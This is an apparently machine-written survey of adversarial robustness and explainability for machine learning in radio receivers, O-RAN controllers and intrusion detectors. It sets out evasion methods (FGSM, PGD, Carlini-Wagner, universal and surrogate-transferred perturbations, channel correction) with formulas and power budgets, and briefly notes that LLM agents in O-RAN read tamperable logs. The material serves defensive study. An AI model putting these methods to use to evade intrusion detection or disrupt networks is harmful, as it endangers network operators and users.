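# Adversarial robustness and explainability of machine learning in communication networks

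## Learned models in networks, attacks on them, and explanations of them

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone tampers with its inputs or training data. Explainability is how well a person can find out why a model gave a particular output. Researchers now study both in communication networks, where engineers increasingly use learned models, which are programs fitted to examples rather than written out as rules. Networks also make it unusually easy for strangers to influence a model's inputs. A radio receiver takes in whatever anyone nearby transmits on its frequency, and an intrusion detector has to read the intruder's own packets.

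Most of the models that researchers have attacked are in radio receivers, mobile network controllers, or traffic monitoring systems.

### The radio receiver

A receiver turns the wave at its antenna into a stream of number pairs called I/Q samples. The in-phase number I and the quadrature number Q give the strengths of two reference waves a quarter of a cycle apart, and together they determine the signal's amplitude and phase at that instant. A sample with I = 3 and Q = 4 has an amplitude of √(3² + 4²) = 5, a phase of about 53 degrees and a power of 5² = 25, in the receiver's units. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists many uses for such data, including sensing which frequencies are free and recognising an individual transmitter.

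Attack research often targets the modulation classifier. A transmitter encodes bits by switching its signal among a fixed set of amplitudes, phases or frequencies, and the modulation scheme is the choice of set. The classifier identifies the scheme from a short run of I/Q samples. Usama, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens*, attacked a classifier that had learned eight digital schemes from a public dataset. They chose targets at this level of the network because the research there was mature and open models and data were available. This convenience probably explains much of the attention that signal classifiers get, so the attention is not evidence that they are a network's weakest part. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, describe other learned models in the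 receiver, which estimate how the path through the air has distorted a signal, recognise jamming and choose the direction of an antenna beam.

Anyone with a transmitter in range can influence the input, since radio waves add up at the antenna and the receiver digitises the sum. The attacker's main constraint is power. Engineers state power ratios in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 10 dB is a factor of ten and 3 dB is a factor of about two. Suppose the signal has an average power of 25, like the sample above, and the background noise 0.25. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is then 100, or 20 dB. If an attacker's added signal also arrives with a power of 0.25, its perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is 1, or 0 dB, and its perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is 1/100, or −20 dB. Division becomes subtraction in decibels, so PSR = PNR − SNR.

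The dataset that Usama and colleagues used covers SNRs from −20 dB, where the noise is a hundred times stronger than the signal, to 18 dB, where the signal is about 63 times stronger than the noise. An attack may need little power. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Empowered Communication Systems and Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports success rates above 90% against a model that does Wi-Fi fingerprinting from measurements of the radio channel, at a PSR of about −18 dB, which means the added signal has under 2% of the legitimate signal's power. These success rates do not establish whether a perturbation of that size would reach a distant receiver in the intended shape.

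### The controller of a mobile network

Running a mobile network means deciding which cell serves each phone, how much spectrum each service gets and which cells can switch off when demand is low. The O-RAN architecture opens these decisions to outside software. It splits the base station into parts that different vendors can supply, connects them through open interfaces and adds controllers that run applications. The near-real-time radio access network (RAN) intelligent controller, or RIC, runs applications called xApps in control loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. A slower controller runs rApps, which handle decisions that can wait longer than a second.

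An xApp mostly receives summary measurements such as data rates, delays, signal strengths and the share of radio resources in use. Mayhoub and colleagues describe one xApp that uses a neural network to sort users' traffic into four categories from 17 such measurements, and another that uses signal strengths from several cells to choose which one each phone should join. An rApp in the same survey forecasts load and switches cells off and on to save energy. Kirana, Keyela and colleagues (2026), in *ML-Enabled Open RAN*, call reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, the preferred method for O-RAN, largely because it can keep adapting as traffic and interference change. Much of this is still research. Several of the applications ran on simulators or laboratory testbeds, though one energy-saving design was validated on a commercial dataset from Vodafone.

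Many parties can reach these inputs. Phones supply some of the measurements, parts of the base station supply others, and applications from different vendors run side by side on the controller. *Rogue Cell* (2025) places the attacker in an untrusted cell and targets the xApp that steers traffic; it also lists earlier work in which the attacks come from an ordinary user device. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) distinguishes internal adversaries, which are malicious xApps or rApps already running on a controller, from external ones, who exploit a weak interface or exposed traffic. Applications may also reuse each other's predictions, as Mayhoub and colleagues point out, so a wrong output from one model can become an input to another. The newest designs in their survey add agents built on large language models. Besides the measurements, these agents read operators'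 instructions and system logs, which an attacker could also tamper with.

### The traffic monitor

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) examines traffic and flags attacks. A NIDS that uses machine learning often works on flows, where a flow is the packets of one exchange between two machines. Software computes numbers from each flow, such as the count of packets, their sizes and the intervals between them, and the model uses those numbers to classify the flow as harmless or as a type of attack. Related models sort harmless traffic by application or service.

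An attacker on a network writes most of the input that the detector sees. An intruder can delay packets, pad them or add new ones, as long as the intrusion still works. Wang and colleagues report success rates of 63% to 100% for attacks on neural networks trained on three well-known network datasets, and of at most 35.7% for another attack that perturbed traffic to get past a network intrusion detection system (NIDS). The two results do not contradict each other, because the models, data and attacks all differ. A success rate also means little without knowing whether the attacker edited the numbers that the detector computes (a feature-space attack) or the packets themselves (a traffic-space attack). Only someone with access to the inside of the detector can edit those numbers directly.

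### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, timing and point of access. Reports in two papers that an attack "works" may mean very different things if the attackers differ in any of these.

An attacker may want to cause any error or one particular error. Suppose f(x) is the model's output on an input x, and δ is what the attacker adds to x. An untargeted attack needs a small δ for which f(x + δ) differs from f(x), while a targeted attack needs one for which f(x + δ) = t, where t is a chosen wrong output. In both cases the altered input x + δ is called an adversarial example. Any error will do for a jammer who wants communication to fail. An intruder needs the model to classify the intrusion as harmless, because mistaking it for a different attack would still raise an alarm. When a network model outputs a quantity instead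 of a label, the attacker tries to push that quantity to a harmful value. Wang and colleagues cite attacks on models that allocate transmit power in antenna arrays, which cause the models to output allocations that the system cannot carry out.

Attacks classified by the attacker's knowledge are usually divided into white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model completely, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to its parameters or gradients (the derivatives of the output with respect to the input). In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. Papers use "black-box" for different levels of knowledge and access. Usama and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows nothing about the model. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) allows the attacker to use the model and see its outputs, and *Black-Box Evasion Attacks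 on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* assumes access to the network's measurements or to the model's outputs, through a legitimate or leaked programming interface.

With that much access, an attacker can train a surrogate model that imitates the target, compute adversarial examples against the surrogate, and try them on the target. Usama and colleagues tested a version of this by taking 200 perturbations that had worked against one learned radio link and sending them into another. The second receiver's accuracy fell from 95% to nearly 80% during the attack and recovered afterwards. The two systems shared most of their architecture, which surely helped, so the result is better evidence that transfer is possible than of what an attacker unfamiliar with the target's design would achieve.

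Attacks on machine-learning models can take place during training or after it. An evasion attack changes the inputs to a trained model in use. A poisoning attack changes the data on which the model trains. A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model performs normally on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests will not find the backdoor. The O-RAN literature does not always use these terms in this way. Mayhoub and colleagues speak of poisoned measurements when false values enter a running control loop, and *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* describes its evasion attacks as data poisoning through access to inference data (inference is the use of a trained model). By the usual definitions both are evasion, although the same false values also become poisoning if the operator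 later trains on them.

The 2026 paper on energy costs reproduces a top-ten list of attacks on machine learning from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The list also includes stealing a model, reconstructing its training data, and finding out whether a given record was in that data. Model stealing matters for robustness because it gives the attacker a surrogate model. The other two threaten privacy but do not by themselves make a model err.

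How freely the attacker can choose δ depends on the point of access. A perturbation sent over the air has to fit a power budget, and the channel alters it and noise is added before it reaches the receiver. A perturbation in traffic has to consist of valid packets. In a shared database on an O-RAN controller, a malicious application with write permission can replace a stored measurement directly, with no channel in between. This is closest to the textbook attack, in which someone adds numbers to an input, but the attacker must already have software on the operator's platform.

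### How attributions work

Some models, such as small decision trees, need no separate explanation because an engineer can read them as a set of if-then rules. Nobody can read a deep neural network this way, so researchers analyse the trained model from outside or trace signals through it. The most common result is an attribution, a score for each input feature that measures how much it contributed to one output. The features might be packet sizes and intervals for an intrusion detector, or individual I/Q samples for a modulation classifier.

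SHAP computes attributions from Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players who contributed unequally. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let N be the set of all n features and v(S) the output when only the features in the set S are present. Feature i then receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

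The bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to the set S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. So the Shapley value of feature i is the average change in output from adding it, over all orderings.

Take a detector that outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious a flow looks. Feature A is a very short interval between packets and feature B is an unusual packet size. With neither present the score is 0.2, with A alone 0.5, with B alone 0.4, and with both 0.9. Two orders are possible:

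| Order of arrival | Rise due to A | Rise due to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A receives 0.4 and B receives 0.3. They sum to 0.7, which equals the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. This property makes SHAP attractive for reading alerts. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) writes the explanation as a base value plus one term per feature.

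An exact calculation with n features requires evaluating 2ⁿ sets, which is already 131,072 for the xApp with 17 measurements and far too many to evaluate for a window of I/Q samples with hundreds of numbers. Practical versions therefore use the structure of decision trees (TreeSHAP) or approximate the values for neural networks (Deep SHAP). A detector also needs a number as input for every feature, so the software has to replace each absent feature with a value, normally from reference data. Different replacement values can give different attributions.

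LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The slopes of the linear model are the attributions. In the detector example, equal weights on the four combinations give slopes of 0.4 and 0.3 again. As more weight goes to the real input, which has both features present, the slopes approach 0.5 and 0.4. They need not sum to 0.7. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works even when the vendor doesn't disclose the model's internals.

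Integrated gradients requires the inside of the model, or at least its derivatives. It starts from a neutral baseline input x′, for instance an all-zero signal, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up along the way how strongly the output F responds to each feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores also sum to the total change, F(x) − F(x′). The simplest formula that reproduces the four detector scores is F = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.2b + 0.2ab, with a and b running from 0 to 1. For this formula, integrated gradients gives A 0.4 and B 0.3, the same as the Shapley values, but the agreement depends on the formula. If ab is replaced by a²b, the four corner scores stay the same, and so do the Shapley values, but integrated gradients now gives A two thirds of the last term instead of half. Two correct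 calculations can therefore rank or weigh features differently on the same input, because they measure slightly different things.

### What people expect of explanations, and what worries them

Work on explanations is most advanced in intrusion detection. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a series of explainable detectors from 2022 onwards, and *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) treats applying SHAP and LIME to such detectors as too well established to count as a contribution. Work on radio is less advanced. Xiao and colleagues judge that explainability is at an early stage of being integrated into wireless systems, with most efforts reusing tools from image and language work. Much of their survey recommends methods for models that nobody has yet explained.

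Senevirathna, La and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on XAI for Beyond 5G Security*, give the detection of adversarial events as a main reason for wanting interpretable models. A model may mislabel an adversarial example because it gives weight to features that seldom matter for ordinary inputs, and the attributions could reveal this even when the input looks normal. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the definition of an attribution does not guarantee it.

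People also hope that explanations will reveal a model's weaknesses before an attacker finds them. If a detector relies heavily on one number that any sender can change, an engineer who sees this in the attributions can retrain it. Xiao and colleagues, for example, describe a method for explaining a neural network that estimates a radio channel across many subcarriers (narrow slices of the frequency band). The method freezes the estimator and trains a second network to add as much noise as possible to each subcarrier while keeping the estimate accurate. The estimator depends on the subcarriers that tolerate little noise.

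That map would be just as useful to a jammer, since it shows where a little added power does the most damage. The first worry is therefore that explanations inform attackers. Part of the survey by Senevirathna and colleagues covers the security problems that explanations may add, and *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on explanation-guided black-box attacks against intrusion detectors.

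Explanations can also be wrong, or right about the model but misleading about the world. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* cautions that SHAP and LIME describe associations inside a fitted model and do not by themselves establish what causes an attack or whether an analyst should believe the alert. Xiao and colleagues report that some radio models looked interpretable on maps of their activity over time and frequency, yet relied too much on cues from signal power and lost accuracy sharply under practical impairments. They name two properties to test, faithfulness and stability. An explanation is faithful if masking the features it marks as important degrades the output, and stable if it stays much the same after small changes to the input or after retraining. Stability is hard to achieve in radio because the channel changes from moment to moment. An explanation for a near-real-time controller also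 has to fit into a loop that may last only 10 milliseconds.

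## How a small perturbation misleads a radio signal classifier

To fool a modulation classifier, an attacker needs a perturbation that changes the output but is weak enough to pass for noise. Random perturbations of that strength seldom work, so attackers use the model's derivatives to find which changes to the I/Q samples are most likely to cause a misclassification.

### Stepping along the gradient

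A classifier assigns a probability to each modulation scheme. Its loss on a signal is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct scheme. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and rises to about 2.3 when it falls to 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss small over many labelled signals. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) point out in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* that an untargeted attack is the inverse of this process. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to make the loss large.

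Write L(x, y) for the loss on a signal x with correct label y. Near x, the loss is almost a linear function of the perturbation δ:

$$L(x+\delta,\,y)\approx L(x,y)+\delta^{\mathsf T}g,\qquad g=\nabla_x L(x,y)$$

The gradient g has one entry for each input number, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. The term δᵀg multiplies matching entries of δ and g and adds up the products, and the attacker wants it to be as large as possible for a perturbation of limited size. The best choice depends on how one measures size. Under a limit ε on the L2 norm ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, δ should point along the gradient:

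$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

If the limit applies to each entry separately, every entry should move by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{*}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

Radio papers usually call the L2 version the fast gradient method (FGM). In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the desired wrong label and shifts the signal in the opposite direction to make that label more probable.

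Suppose an input has two numbers, the gradient is (3, −4) and ε is 0.1. The L2 step is (0.06, −0.08), which raises the loss by 0.06 × 3 + 0.08 × 4 = 0.5. A sign step with the same L2 norm is about (0.071, −0.071) and raises the loss by almost as much, 0.495. But the step (0.08, 0.06), which also has norm 0.1, does not raise the loss because it is at right angles to the gradient.

When a classifier has many inputs, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient of the loss, so a random perturbation of n numbers typically changes the loss by only 1/√n as much as the most damaging perturbation of the same power. Modulation classifiers commonly take 256 numbers as input. For them the fraction is 1/16, and by this estimate random noise would need 16² = 256 times the power (24 dB more) to have the same effect. The advantage was smaller in an experiment by Flowers and colleagues.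 FGSM with a tenth of the signal's power reduced the accuracy of an eleven-class classifier to below random guessing, and Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, about six times as much, to do the same damage. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is accurate only close to the original signal, and a perturbation this strong is probably too large for that to hold.

By the same reasoning, longer inputs should be easier to attack, because the attacker can spread the perturbation over more numbers. Flowers and colleagues tested this by training the same network on windows of 128, 256 and 512 I/Q samples. With very weak perturbations, the network with the longest window was the most accurate, as it was without an attack. When the perturbation was stronger than about 15 dB below the signal, the order reversed and the shortest window did best. Lengthening the window to gain accuracy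 therefore also makes the classifier more vulnerable to attack.

### Measuring a perturbation by its power

An attacker on a radio signal classifier is limited by transmit power and the risk that the added signal stands out from the noise. Unlike in image recognition, the change doesn't have to be invisible to a person, because nobody looks at the I/Q samples in a receiver. A perturbation δ of n numbers has an average power of ‖δ‖₂²/n per number, so limiting its L2 norm limits its power. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) chose the L2 norm for this reason in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*. They also introduced the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) and the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), and proposed treating a perturbation as nearly imperceptible if its PNR is at most 1 (0 dB).

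At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation with a PSR of −10 dB has a tenth of the signal's power and the same power as the noise, since PNR = PSR + SNR = −10 + 10 = 0 dB. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) uses an SNR of 18 dB and a PSR of −20 dB in its tests. This gives a PNR of −2 dB, so the perturbation has about 63% of the noise's power.

A perturbation with a low PNR can still be stronger than the signal. At an SNR of −20 dB, a perturbation with a PNR of 0 dB has a hundred times the signal's power. Results at a given PNR are easiest to interpret at a high SNR, where the perturbation is small compared with the signal.

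To run an attack at a chosen PNR, a researcher has to convert it into a limit ε. Recorded signals already contain noise, so the power of the recording is the signal power plus the noise power, or (SNR + 1) times the noise power. From this, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, derive

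$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PNR}\cdot\lVert x\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{SNR}+1}}$$

where both ratios are plain numbers and not decibels. For an SNR of 10 and a PNR of 1, ε is ‖x‖₂/√11, about 0.30 of the recording's norm. So a perturbation that looks modest by power, at a tenth of the signal, has nearly a third of its amplitude. Someone who plotted the two waveforms would see the difference.

FGSM needs a different conversion because it changes both I and Q by ε in every sample, which adds a power of 2ε² per sample. Flowers and colleagues used signals with eight samples per symbol (a symbol is one step of the modulation) and an energy of 1 per symbol. A perturbation 10 dB weaker has an energy of 0.1 per symbol, so 16ε² = 0.1 and ε is about 0.079. Because the changes all have the same magnitude, the perturbation appeared as a box-shaped pattern in the Q samples of a signal with binary phase-shift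 keying (BPSK), which carries its bits in two opposite phases. The perturbation was easy to identify there, but harder to make out in the I samples, where it was mixed with the signal.

### Repeated steps and the Carlini-Wagner attack

One step uses only the gradient at the original signal. After the step, the gradient usually points elsewhere, so an attacker can do better by recomputing it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, whenever the total perturbation exceeds the limit, pulls it back:

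$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\bigl(x_k+\eta\,\nabla_x L(x_k,y)\bigr),\qquad \Pi_\varepsilon(z)=x_0+\varepsilon\,\frac{z-x_0}{\max(\varepsilon,\lVert z-x_0\rVert_2)}$$

Here x₀ is the original signal and η sets the step length. The projection Π leaves z unchanged if it lies within distance ε of x₀, and otherwise moves it straight toward x₀ until it is at distance ε. Zhang and colleagues instead rescale the perturbation to length ε at every iteration, so that every adversarial example has the PNR they want to test. Their first iteration therefore matches the one-step attack at full power, and later iterations only improve the perturbation's direction. The loop stops once the label is wrong.

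*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) describes the Carlini-Wagner attack, published in 2017, as a search for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. FGSM and PGD instead fix the size of the perturbation and raise the loss as far as they can. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, an optimiser adjusts the perturbation to reduce the sum of its size and a penalty that remains until the classifier outputs the wrong label. A constant sets the weight of the penalty. If the constant is too small, the optimiser favours shrinking the perturbation over changing the label, and the attack fails. If it is too large, the attack succeeds but uses more power than it needs, so the attacker usually tries several values. The search takes much more computation than one gradient step, and the attacker learns the necessary power only at the end.

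### Sadeghi and Larsson's attack on VT-CNN2

Most later work on signal classifiers starts from a 2018 paper by Sadeghi and Larsson. They attacked VT-CNN2, a network with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters along their input, and two ordinary layers. They chose it because its code and its dataset, RML2016.10a, were public.

O'Shea and West released that dataset in 2016. It contains 220,000 software-generated signals, 1,000 for each combination of eleven modulation schemes (eight digital and three analogue) and twenty SNRs from −20 to 18 dB. Each signal is a window of 128 I/Q samples, or 256 numbers. Half the signals were used for training and half for testing.

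The white-box attack improves on plain FGM in two ways. FGM always uses the largest perturbation allowed, even when a weaker one would work, and an untargeted FGM step follows only one direction, away from the correct label. Sadeghi and Larsson compute a direction towards each possible label and use bisection to find the shortest step in that direction that makes the classifier wrong. If the limit is 1 and the label changes at 0.3, the search tries 0.5 (wrong label), 0.25 (still correct) and 0.375 (wrong), halving the remaining interval each time. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the limit. The attacker then uses the direction that needs the least power.

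At all three signal-to-noise ratios tested, the classifier misclassified every signal when this attack's perturbation was about as strong as the noise. Perturbations at least ten times weaker than the noise still reduced accuracy considerably.

Bisection finds a perturbation power at which the label changes, but it can miss the lowest one if the label does not stay wrong as the power rises. Flowers and colleagues raised the power of an FGSM perturbation on a single signal with 16-level quadrature amplitude modulation (16-QAM). The classifier mislabelled the signal when the perturbation was still nearly 30 dB below it. At the highest powers, however, the output moved back towards the correct answer, and the classifier only narrowly preferred 64-QAM to 16-QAM. A BPSK signal in the same study was much harder to disguise, and needed a perturbation within 15 dB of its own power. With the perturbation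 10 dB below the signal, the classifier mistook BPSK for another scheme of the same broad family. These are only two signals, but they suggest that an average success rate hides large differences between schemes, and that targets from an unrelated family are harder to reach.

### One perturbation for many signals

The white-box attack requires the attacker to know the exact signal before it reaches the receiver. This is hard for a jammer, who would have to observe the signal, compute the gradient and transmit the perturbation while the signal was still arriving. A universal perturbation does not depend on the exact signal, so the attacker can compute it in advance and add it to any incoming signal.

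Researchers in image recognition already had a method for computing universal perturbations, but it had to solve a separate attack for each of many inputs, over and over. Sadeghi and Larsson found a shortcut. They took a random set of N signals, computed the gradient of the loss for each and scaled every gradient to length 1. Call the results n₁ to n_N. If many of them lie near a common line, a step along that line should affect many signals. Principal component analysis finds this line as the unit vector v₁ with the largest sum of squared products:

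$$v_1=\underset{\lVert v\rVert_2=1}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(n_i^{\mathsf T}v\bigr)^2,\qquad \delta=p_{\max}\,v_1$$

where p_max is the largest norm the attacker allows. Because of the squares, v₁ and −v₁ score equally, although one may raise the loss on most signals and the other lower it. An attacker would be wise to test both. With 50 signals the calculation took 0.3 seconds on one graphics card, while the older method took between 20 and 31 seconds, depending on the power allowed.

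At a PSR of −10 dB, this single perturbation cut VT-CNN2's accuracy by half, doing more damage than the older universal perturbation and far more than Gaussian noise of equal power. At an SNR of 10 dB, that PSR corresponds to a PNR of 0 dB, the level at which the white-box attack fooled the classifier every time. Not knowing the signal therefore makes the attack much less effective, though it still works much better than ordinary jamming.

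Timing is another obstacle, because a perturbation computed for samples 1 to 128 will usually start at some other point in the receiver's window. Sadeghi and Larsson shifted their universal perturbation circularly by random amounts, moving the numbers pushed off one end to the other, and found that it worked nearly as well. An attacker can make use of this by transmitting the same 128-sample pattern repeatedly, since any 128-sample window of that transmission contains a circular shift of the pattern. VT-CNN2's sliding filters may explain part of the tolerance to shifts, because a filter responds to a shape wherever it occurs. In these experiments, they added the perturbation directly to the classifier's input, with no fading or frequency error between the attacker and the receiver.

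### Attacking through a surrogate

An attacker who cannot see inside the classifier can compute the perturbation on a surrogate network. Sadeghi and Larsson computed a universal perturbation for a fully connected network with five hidden layers, quite unlike the convolutional VT-CNN2. They randomly shifted this perturbation and sent it to VT-CNN2, where it was about as effective as a universal perturbation computed from VT-CNN2 itself. Because the test combined the change of network with the shifts, it does not measure either effect alone, but neither can have weakened the attack much if the two together weakened it so little. The test assumes that the attacker has the target's training data, which a real attacker might not have.

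In *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification*, Usama, Qadir and Al-Fuqaha (2019) assumed an attacker with less access, who can only query the classifier as a normal user would. The attacker trains a surrogate on the labels the classifier returns, then runs the Carlini-Wagner attack on the surrogate. They built the surrogate using a tenth of the test signals in RML2016.10a and attacked one convolutional classifier and one recurrent classifier, which processes the samples in sequence. They report a 60% drop in performance for both but give no PNR or PSR, so the result cannot be compared with the others, because a strong enough perturbation will fool any classifier.

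Zhang and colleagues, whose work first appeared in a journal in 2023, give the clearest measure of how much less effective an attack is when the attacker uses a surrogate. They attacked a small transformer, a network that relates every part of the signal to every other part, using RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. The following accuracies are for an undefended model at a PNR of −10 dB, which at this SNR means a perturbation with 1% of the signal's power. Some are calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

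| Attack on the undefended transformer | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD computed on a surrogate transformer | about 64% |
| FGM computed on the target | about 55% |
| PGD computed on the target | about 37% |

Accuracy was still only about 79% when the transferred perturbation was ten times weaker, so the classifier makes many of its errors even with little perturbation. At −10 dB, the transferred attack lowers accuracy by perhaps 15 percentage points, and an attacker who knows the target model lowers it by another 27. Both surrogate models were transformers like the target, one smaller and one larger.

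Sadeghi and Larsson's attack, by contrast, transferred with almost no loss. The difference may be that they transferred a universal perturbation, which exploits a weakness common to many signals. Such a weakness may well be common to many models trained on the same data. PGD fits a perturbation to one signal and one model, and much of that fit is useless on another model.

### Tests on newer classifiers

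The 2018 and 2019 results concern small networks that researchers have largely stopped using. *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (2026) describes the move from convolutional and recurrent classifiers to transformers and to hybrids of the two. The data have changed less, and RML2016.10a was still a benchmark in *Modulation Consistency-based Contrastive Learning for Self-Supervised Automatic Modulation Classification* (2026), a decade after its release. Much of the evidence on these attacks therefore depends on one set of simulated signals.

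A newer architecture does not by itself stop the attack. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, tested a vision transformer, which cuts the signal into short patches and compares them. They perturbed 1,000 test signals from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. At a PNR of 0 dB, PGD succeeded on almost all of the signals against the plain transformer and against three classifiers with existing defences, including adversarial training. VT-CNN2 had failed completely at the same noise-level budget seven years earlier. FGM, which takes a single step, succeeded on 58% to 73% of the signals, depending on the classifier, so a defence tested only against one-step attacks can look much better than it is.

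*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of attacks, seven in all, on a residual network, which is a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers. The network sorts signals from a larger dataset, RML2018.01A, into 24 schemes. The attacks include PGD, Carlini-Wagner, a version of PGD that carries momentum from step to step and so tends to transfer better, and AutoAttack, which combines four methods. They also include a black-box attack with 50 steps of 30 trial perturbations each, which requires roughly 1,500 queries per signal, more than most receivers would answer for an outsider.

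Liu and colleagues report the strength of their PGD attack as a limit on the change to each input value, not as a power ratio. This limit caps the perturbation's power but does not determine it, so their results cannot be placed exactly on the PNR scale. Their windows are also eight times longer than those in RML2016.10a. Given the earlier finding on input length, this may make the classifier easier to fool at a given PSR.

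Larger models are not always more robust to attack. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) compares models that recognise people's activities from how their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. A simple fully connected network often withstood attacks better than a deep residual network or a transformer. This task differs from modulation classification, so the ranking may not carry over, but the result is a reason to doubt that making classifiers larger will be enough to protect them.

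Engineers train a wireless foundation model once on broad radio data and then adapt it to many tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026) warns that one perturbation may disturb several applications at once, because they all use the same internal representation of the signal. This is plausible, especially since universal perturbations have succeeded across different networks, but nobody seems to have published a measured evasion attack on a foundation model that reads I/Q samples. The nearest test is a case study in *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G* (2025), in which an attacker uses gradients to perturb the channel measurements that reach Port-LLM, a large language model that predicts the best position for a movable antenna. Because Port-LLM does not classify signals, the test is only indirect evidence about signal classifiers.

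## What the radio channel does to an attack

Sadeghi and Larsson added their perturbations directly to the classifier's input. An attacker outside the receiver has to transmit the perturbation, and the radio channel weakens it, shifts its phase and delays it.

Engineers describe the change in strength and phase with one complex number h, called the channel. Its size |h| is the factor by which the amplitude changes, and its angle is the rotation of the phase. Treating each I/Q sample as a complex number too, with I as the real part and Q as the imaginary part, sample j at the receiver is

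$$r_j=h^{\mathrm t}_j\,x_j+h^{\mathrm a}_j\,\delta_j+n_j$$

Here x is the legitimate signal, sent through the channel hᵗ; δ is the attacker's perturbation, sent through the channel hᵃ; and n is the noise. The formula assumes that the attacker's sample j arrives together with the legitimate sample j and that no echo arrives late enough to spill into the next sample, but neither assumption is safe outside a simulation.

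### Phase errors

An attacker can make up for a weak channel by transmitting more power, but extra power does not correct a wrong phase. Suppose again that the gradient of the loss is (3, −4) and the attacker sends the step (0.06, −0.08), where the two numbers are now the I and Q of one sample. The step raises the loss by 0.5 if it arrives unchanged. If the channel rotates it by 60 degrees, it arrives as about (0.099, 0.012) and raises the loss by only 0.25. If the channel rotates it by 90 degrees, it arrives as (0.08, 0.06), at right angles to the gradient, and does not change the loss.

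In general, when δ points along the gradient g and the channel rotates every sample by the same angle θ, the first-order rise in the loss is

$$\Delta L\approx |h|\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2\,\lVert g\rVert_2\cos\theta$$

A phase error of 60 degrees halves the attack's gain, 90 degrees removes it, and 180 degrees reverses it, making the correct label more likely. To first order, the gain is proportional to the cosine of the phase error, which averages to zero over all angles, so an attacker who knows nothing about the phase gains nothing on average, however strong the transmitter.

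The phase error can also change during an attack, because no two oscillators run at exactly the same frequency. At 5 GHz, a mismatch of one part in a million is 5,000 cycles a second, so a perturbation that starts in phase with the signal is 90 degrees off after 0.05 milliseconds.

### Correcting for a known channel

In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020), Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues simulated an attacker's channel with loss over distance, shadowing by obstacles and Rayleigh fading. Rayleigh fading is the random variation that results when many reflected copies of a wave add up. They attacked the VT-CNN2 classifier at an SNR of 10 dB. When they sent Sadeghi and Larsson's perturbation through this channel without correcting for the channel's effects, the classifier was almost as accurate at low PNRs as with no attack.

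An attacker who knows the classifier, the signal at the receiver and the channel h exactly can use channel inversion, which divides each sample of the desired perturbation by h so that the perturbation arrives with its intended shape. The attacker can instead multiply each sample by the conjugate of h, the complex number with the same magnitude and the opposite angle. Both methods cancel the channel's phase rotation, but inversion puts most of the power into the samples where the channel is weakest, while the conjugate method puts it where the channel is strongest.

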